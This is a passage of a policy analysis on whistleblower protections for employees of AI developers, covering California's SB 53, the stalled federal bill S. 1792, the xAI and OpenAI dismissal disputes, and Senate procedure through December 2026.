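But AI employees could matter more than employees do in fraud cases. Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud, but found no such advantage when they gave larger frauds more weight. They think this is because outsiders will go to the trouble of gathering information when the stakes are high. With an unreleased AI model, outsiders usually can't do that even then, because they have no access to it.

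### Do AI employees know and trust the channels?

AIWI's interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers suggest that many whistleblower protections don't work. *Call on AI Companies* reports that many interviewees didn't know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting systems. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Such retaliation would be especially hard to prove, since a manager can usually find another reason for leaving someone off a project.

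AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, and employees who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

AIWI designed a more careful survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers concerns that employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate reports and which channels are available. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI tries to screen out impostors with questions only an insider could answer. AIWI plans to publish a report that will not compare or rank the companies, so it may not show whether one developer's channels work better than another's.

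The companies' own descriptions of their policies give employees some reason for doubt. Two of the developers that answered questions from the Future of Life Institute (2025) said they had no specific timelines for acknowledging a report, giving updates or reaching an outcome. An employee there might wait months without knowing whether anyone had read her report. Transformer noted in December 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to publishing statistics on how many people used its reporting channels or what happened to their reports.

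Some employees have gone to journalists instead, a route that the new protections do not cover. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through the press. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. AIWI judged that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in every case.

### California's first year

The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports under SB 53 is due to the legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027. It must cover the reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed, according to the statute's text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

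The attorney general's report will leave out employees who used only their company's anonymous channel or went only to a federal agency. It will also leave out warnings from employees outside the safety-related jobs that SB 53 covers, even if section 1102.5 protected those warnings. The law doesn't require the attorney general to state how many of the employees counted suffered retaliation or whether their warnings led to any action. The attorney general must also omit information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or an employee's confidentiality, which might leave little more than a total if there are only a few warnings.

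The total will be hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight covered employees each discover a different serious problem in a year, and that each has a 30% chance of reporting it without legal protection and a 50% chance with it. Protection raises the expected number of reports from 2.4 to 4, but the chance of exactly three reports is about 25% without protection and 22% with it. If the attorney general announced three reports, the legislature could infer almost nothing about whether the law had worked, even though in this example it raises each employee's chance of reporting by two-thirds.

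According to the National Law Review, the Office of Emergency Services will also begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. These could be compared with employees' reports. If developers reported many incidents and employees reported none, either the companies were disclosing problems promptly or their employees were afraid to report them.

Officials can also affect the number of reports by asking for them. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* explains that in September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. If complaints rise there, the increase may be due more to the invitation than to any change in legal protection.

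### The lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in a California state court on 9 June 2026 (Berg, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, 2026). He now heads an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's allegation that he repeatedly told executives that releasing the Grok chatbot without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, promote discrimination and share instructions for weapons of mass destruction. He had scheduled a presentation of his safety findings for mid-September 2025. Before he could give it, he says, his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him. This is one side's account, and xAI had not formally commented when Financial Express published it.

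Kim lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so the case will not directly test the new law. His lawyers want the court to declare that xAI violated California's whistleblower protections. If they rely on section 1102.5, they must show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of law. That may be why the complaint discusses unlawful acts at length, in addition to dangerous ones.

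Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented metrics to avoid an audit that European Union rules required for another model. This is the most conventional report of lawbreaking in the case, but section 1102.5 refers to federal, state and local law, so it might not protect someone who reports a breach of European rules.

Even if SB 53 had applied, Kim might not have been a covered employee. He led work on research tools for post-training, the stage in which developers adjust how a trained model behaves. An employee can warn about safety for months without safety being part of his job, so a court would have to decide whether Kim's role made him responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

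### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive and its vice president of product policy, who had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes both sides. OpenAI reportedly told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. It said publicly that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company". Beiermeister replied, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that she had been on a leave of absence before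 the dismissal.

The order of events is consistent with both accounts. A company that wanted to punish an employee for objecting to a launch might well act soon afterwards, but an employee who objects can also face an unrelated complaint. The public statements don't establish which happened.

Other evidence could help show why OpenAI dismissed her, including whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to adult mode, who made the decision, and what they knew. OpenAI's account would be stronger if it had dismissed other managers over similar complaints, or if people who shared her objection had kept their jobs. Her account would be stronger if OpenAI had only warned others for similar conduct. Most of this evidence would be in personnel files and private messages, which the company controls and has a legitimate reason to keep confidential, partly to protect the colleague.

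The burden of proof could therefore decide a case like this one. Under a "but for" test, the employee would have to prove her case using records she might never have seen. The stronger statutes would put most of that burden on the company.

A favourable burden of proof helps an employee only if the law covers her objection. Beiermeister had raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Section 1102.5 would protect her for raising them only if she reasonably believed that the plan would break a law. SB 53 had just taken effect, but its threshold for catastrophic risk poorly suits an argument about sexual content. An employee in her position might have to show which law the product would break before a court considered why she lost her job.

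## How broad is the support, and why has the federal bill not passed?

Senator Grassley's bill, S. 1792, has sponsors from both parties. He introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it the same day to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which seems never to have acted on it. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it without a recorded vote and failed. Neither chamber is known to have passed it by the start of December, and it will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

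### Sponsors and endorsements

By June 2026, seven senators had sponsored or cosponsored the bill, three Republicans and four Democrats. Grassley's first five cosponsors were Coons, Klobuchar, Schatz, Blackburn and Hawley (Office of Senator Coons, 2025), and a Michigan Democrat joined later. Obernolte and Lieu's House version is H.R. 3460.

The U.S. Senate bill had only seven cosponsors, and a June 2026 profile of the bill recorded no new ones for more than eight months. But more cosponsors would not have guaranteed progress. The same profile lists a House bill on paid family leave that had 201 cosponsors and was still in committee. Two other House labour bills had only 31 and 23 cosponsors, and both had left committee and were eligible for a floor vote.

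Who the sponsors are probably matters more. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but S. 1792 is a labour bill, so its first vote would be in the HELP Committee, where he does not sit. Hawley was the only one of HELP's 23 members who had cosponsored it. The other 11 Republicans and the Democrats on the committee may not have opposed the bill, but Grassley had few allies there.

The 22 groups that wrote to the Senate in 2025 tried to change this by addressing their letter to HELP's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* names all 22. Five work mainly with whistleblowers or on fraud: the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network and Psst.org. Others campaign on AI safety, consumer rights, labour, digital rights or young people's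 use of technology.

The signatories work on a wide range of subjects but are less varied politically. They include Demand Progress, the National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA, which usually side with progressives. The National Decency Coalition is probably the closest to a socially conservative group. No major AI developer, business association or well-known free-market organisation signed. The bill's conservative support therefore comes mostly from individual legislators and commentators, and the letter gives little evidence of what conservative organisations think of it.

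Voters clearly care about AI, but that doesn't mean they support this bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because they fear higher electricity bills. Someone who voted on that basis may have no opinion about retaliation at AI companies. A useful poll would ask about the protections themselves and report the answers by party. It would also mention possible drawbacks, such as leaked trade secrets, because almost any proposal to protect honest employees sounds attractive if the question omits them.

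### Is whistleblower protection generally bipartisan?

Supporters of S. 1792 often present whistleblower protection as something both parties accept. In April 2026 the Senate gave them a good example when it passed S. 874, a bill by the Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, without opposition. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2026) lists the bill under 29 April. The bill protects whistleblowers, including people who work for government contractors, when a federal employee orders retaliation against them.

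S. 874 mainly targets misconduct by federal officials. Conservatives who distrust the government and progressives who want to protect workers can both support that, and no industry has much reason to fight it. S. 1792 would let employees of private companies bring claims against their employers, which gives business groups and their allies in Congress more reason to object.

A bill introduced the day before is closer to S. 1792 in this respect. According to the Senate record on Congress.wiki (2026), Bernie Sanders and 12 Democrats introduced S. 4413, which includes protections for workers who report safety problems. No Republican joined them. The comparison is imperfect because Republicans may have disliked other parts of S. 4413, and many of them are unlikely to partner with Sanders. Still, Grassley attracted two Republicans to a bill that also puts new obligations on private employers,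 so AI seems to have made some difference.

Two weeks later, a dispute about confidentiality agreements at financial companies reached the Senate floor. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued a circular warning these companies that very broad agreements could violate federal whistleblower law, but it later withdrew the circular. On 13 May 2026 Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, moved to take up S.J. Res. 135, a resolution disapproving of the withdrawal, according to Congress.wiki.

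The circular dealt with much the same problem as OpenAI's exit agreements, and Grassley has objected to such agreements for over a decade. But voting for Welch's resolution also meant opposing the Trump administration's decision and supporting an agency that many Republicans dislike. A senator who supported whistleblowers could have voted no for either reason, so the motion is poor evidence of what Republicans think about confidentiality agreements, though it shows how easily the subject gets caught up in other disputes.

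These cases suggest that whistleblower protection is most reliably bipartisan when the accused are government officials. Senators from both parties also support it in some private industries, but they have to negotiate that support each time. Grassley's bill has an advantage because a Republican leads it and many Republicans already distrust large technology companies.

### From the committee to the Senate floor

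A Senate bill normally needs a committee's approval before the Senate debates it. The committee's chairman decides which bills receive a hearing and a vote, so a bill can fail without anyone voting against it. S. 1792 seemed to be failing this way. As of July 2026, 14 months after the bill's referral, its U.S. Senate record listed no committee activity.

Grassley and Coons had by then tried another route, their June amendment to the annual defence bill, to which legislators often attach other measures. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), the defence bill passed in December 2025 included several provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Protection for whistleblowers at private companies is less closely related to defence, although the whistleblower bill's provisions on stolen models give its sponsors a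 national security argument.

Submitting an amendment only makes it available for consideration. Senators submit many more amendments than the Senate adopts. The House and Senate must then agree on a final text, and their negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber has approved or add one that neither has voted on separately.

Grassley next tried to "fast track" the bill by requesting unanimous consent in late September 2026, before Congress left for recess, according to a Legal 500 article. The bill was still pending when the article appeared on 5 November. The article does not name an objector or explain why the attempt failed.

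A senator who objected may never have had to explain why in public. Party leaders usually circulate a request to all senators before anyone makes it on the floor, and a senator can object at that stage. The sponsor may then drop the request or make it anyway to force the objector to speak. Even on the floor, senators don't have to give a reason for objecting, and sometimes one objects on behalf of another.

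### One objection is enough

Unanimous consent takes almost no floor time, which makes it attractive for a bill with few known opponents. But it is a very demanding test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 100 senators independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a bill. The chance that nobody objects is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If each senator has a 2% chance of objecting, the bill has only about a 13% chance of getting through. This estimate is rough because it assumes senators decide independently, when they actually consult one another and their leaders, but it shows how a bill can fail despite overwhelming support.

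Several AI bills failed this way in September 2026. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring an emergency shutdown switch in advanced AI models, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before it imposed broad requirements, and warned that the bill might cover search engines and medical software. He offered instead to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

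S. 1792 would not require anyone to redesign a product, so most of Paul's argument does not apply to it. But the bill covers employers of any size in any industry, as long as the whistleblower's report concerns AI, and a senator who dislikes broad mandates could object to that. If the bill's breadth was the problem, Grassley might overcome it by limiting the bill to large developers. He would then lose some support among critics of present harms, who also want to protect people at companies that use AI without developing it.

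An AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also met a Republican objection. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. Republicans were evidently willing to let a Democrat's bills pass when they did not concern AI safety.

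A Republican sponsor also cannot count on Republican consent, even with the party in the majority. On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes a long-running rift between them over how to regulate AI. Blackburn is also one of the two Republican cosponsors of Grassley's bill, S. 1792, though Cruz's objection to her deepfake bill doesn't show that he objected to Grassley's.

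Democrats used the same power in September, when Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill on who should pay for the electricity infrastructure that data centres need. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, responded by proposing his own, stronger bill, and Ohio's other senator objected to that one. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that the House had passed Husted's bill by 417 votes to 3. Republicans then tried to advance it by recorded vote, but the 57 to 43 result fell short of the 60 votes they needed.

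The data centre bill shows that a nearly unanimous House vote does not guarantee success. Senate Democrats objected that the bill was too weak because it would only require state regulators to consider making companies pay. S. 1792 could meet the same objection if its sponsors weakened it to satisfy Republicans. Senators may also object to a bill they have no complaint about, so that they can trade their consent for a vote on a bill of their own.

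### How preemption divided the supporters

In the House, the Great American AI Act draft combined whistleblower protections with an override of state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena says the override drew more opposition than any other provision.

It would apply to what a developer does before releasing a model. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would remain in force. Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would affect: parts of SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content, and AB 2013, under which developers must publicly summarise the data they used for training. The office said the draft would also turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules.

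Whistleblowers could lose protection in the process. SB 53 protects some safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken, but the draft, as Trahan's office summarised it, would not. If the federal law displaced all of SB 53, those employees would lose that protection. If it displaced only the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, they would keep SB 53's protection and gain the federal one.

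Developers would find a single national rule easier to follow than several state ones, and some legislators think it would help the United States compete with China. Safety advocates can also see some value in strict national rules. The bargain gives each side a reason to accept something it dislikes, and whistleblower protections are useful in it because few people oppose them. A legislator who wants preemption might therefore prefer to keep the protections in the package rather than pass them alone. Obernolte is probably not doing this deliberately, since he also sponsors the separate whistleblower bill in the House.

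The coalition of whistleblower groups that wrote to Congress in December 2025 had already refused such a trade. Its position makes sense if S. 1792 can pass alone. If it can't, the alternative to the package is no federal protection at all, and employees in states with weak laws would lose much by its rejection. Employees in New York and Illinois would gain much less from the package, because those states already protect warnings of serious dangers.

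Republicans also disagree about preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, in some cases by threatening the states' federal funding. Lau and colleagues report that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that an executive order could not block the states. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, also criticised the administration. Republicans who dislike Silicon Valley may trust their own states more than Washington to regulate it.

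As a single bill, the package would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it in July 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. He hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

Obernolte and Trahan put most of the rules on catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, but by November they disagreed about it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. She might go ahead without him.

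Her version would make federal law a floor. For example, if the federal rule gave a developer 15 days to report an incident and a state allowed only five, the developer would have to meet the state's deadline. Under Obernolte's approach, the federal deadline would replace the state's. Most supporters of whistleblower protection would probably prefer a floor, because it can only add to employees' rights. But companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which preemption is mainly meant to prevent.

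### Which explanations fit the record?

Committee jurisdiction best explains why the bill did not advance in its first year. Grassley chose a bill that HELP would control, and only one member of HELP cosponsored it. Cassidy could have scheduled a vote but seems not to have. He may have opposed the bill, put other business first or believed it would fail on the floor, and the committee's inactivity is consistent with all three.

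Low priority probably contributed too. Congress had many AI bills to consider, and the people who controlled the Senate floor had their own projects. John Thune, the majority leader, was working with Klobuchar and Cruz in September to revive another AI safety bill, according to WLRN. Even with his involvement, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

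But low priority alone would not normally defeat a request for unanimous consent, which succeeds unless a senator objects. Unless Grassley dropped his attempt because of timing, at least one senator must have been unwilling to let the bill pass. One senator is enough to block such a request, so we can't tell from the record how many others support the bill or privately oppose it.

White House opposition to new AI rules may explain why somebody objected. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. He had written of rules that would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A ban on firing whistleblowers would not do that, and his published remarks were about much heavier regulation. A cautious Republican might still have wanted to block every new AI mandate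 until the president's position was clearer.

The administration's measures also gave Republicans a reason to wait. On 29 September the administration announced a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Congress, where Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The assessment would be due around the beginning of February 2027, about a month after S. 1792 expires.

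However, the administration was still scrutinizing some AI companies. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. Investigators can ask for documents only if they have some idea of what to look for, and employees could tell them. An official who wants to enforce existing law could therefore support S. 1792 without wanting any new rules for AI models.

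Industry may have opposed the bill quietly, but this is hard to establish. By June 2026 BSA, a trade association for software companies, had made eight lobbying filings that mentioned S. 1792, and it was the only organisation listed in the bill's profile. The filings do not necessarily show whether BSA opposed the bill, supported it or wanted narrower definitions. The bill covers any employer whose workers report AI problems, so many software companies had a reason to follow it even if they did not train advanced models.

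Bundling matters more in the House than in the Senate. The dispute between Obernolte and Trahan may explain why the House did not move first. Obernolte was the natural person to press for the whistleblower bill there, but he was working on a package with a much more controversial provision. The dispute does not explain why S. 1792 stalled in the Senate HELP Committee, because that bill contains no preemption and needs no agreement about audits or incident reports.

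The bill probably stalled because it had little active support in committee, and because Grassley's attempt to bypass the committee needed consent from every senator at a time when Republicans were blocking one another's AI bills. The White House's attitude made an objection more likely. These obstacles could have stopped the bill even without organised opposition to protecting whistleblowers.

### The position in December 2026

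The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues put the new House at at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans, and the Senate at 56 to 44. The new members take office in January, so Republicans still controlled both chambers in December, when the old Congress had its last chance to pass S. 1792 or one of the other proposals.

| Proposal | Last known step | Remaining route in this Congress |
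|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Failed attempt at unanimous consent, late September 2026 | Another request, or a place in a larger bill |
| Amendment 6115 | Grassley and Coons submitted it in June 2026 | The final defence bill |
| Bills split from the Great American AI Act | Some passed the House Science Committee in July 2026 | A combined bill on the House floor |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan was rewriting it in November 2026 | Little time left for committee and floor votes |

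The defence bill looked like the best route, because Congress was going to pass one anyway. On 1 December legislators were still negotiating what to put in it. Among the AI provisions, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China attracted the most attention, after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding some. The bill could include several AI provisions, but each one takes negotiators' time and gives somebody another reason to object. The two leaders did not publicly back the whistleblower amendment to the same degree.

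If none of these routes works, the sponsors will have to start again in January by introducing the bill under a new number, collecting cosponsors and sending it back to committee. They can reuse the text, and perhaps fix some of the drafting problems commentators have found.

They should have an easier time in committee. Democrats will choose the chairmen, and Sanders, who leads HELP's minority, would be the obvious candidate to chair it. He included whistleblower protections in S. 4413, but he also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, so he may prefer to put the protections in a more ambitious bill. That would recreate the bundling problem, with progressives adding the controversial parts this time. Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee, but he never controlled the committee that mattered for this bill.

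The new Democratic majority will have 56 votes in the Senate, where it takes 60 to end debate on most bills. If every Democrat supported the bill, and Grassley, Hawley and Blackburn were all still in the Senate to vote with them, it would have 59. The sponsors would need at least one more Republican, and they would probably find that vote more easily if Grassley led the bill than if only Democrats wrote it. Trump could still veto the bill if it passed.

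The House has begun to organise for more AI legislation. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write and advance bills. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Those rivalries could delay a whistleblower bill under Democrats, as they complicated the Great American AI Act under Republicans.

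Incoming Democratic chairmen have also promised to investigate technology companies, and they plan to examine AI developers' disclosure of safety incidents. They can issue subpoenas, but they will learn more if employees tell them which records to request. Until Congress passes something like S. 1792, an employee fired for helping them may have to rely on state law. More states may offer that protection soon, since Democrats won full control of six additional state governments in November. As more states pass such laws, developers are likely to press Congress harder to override them.
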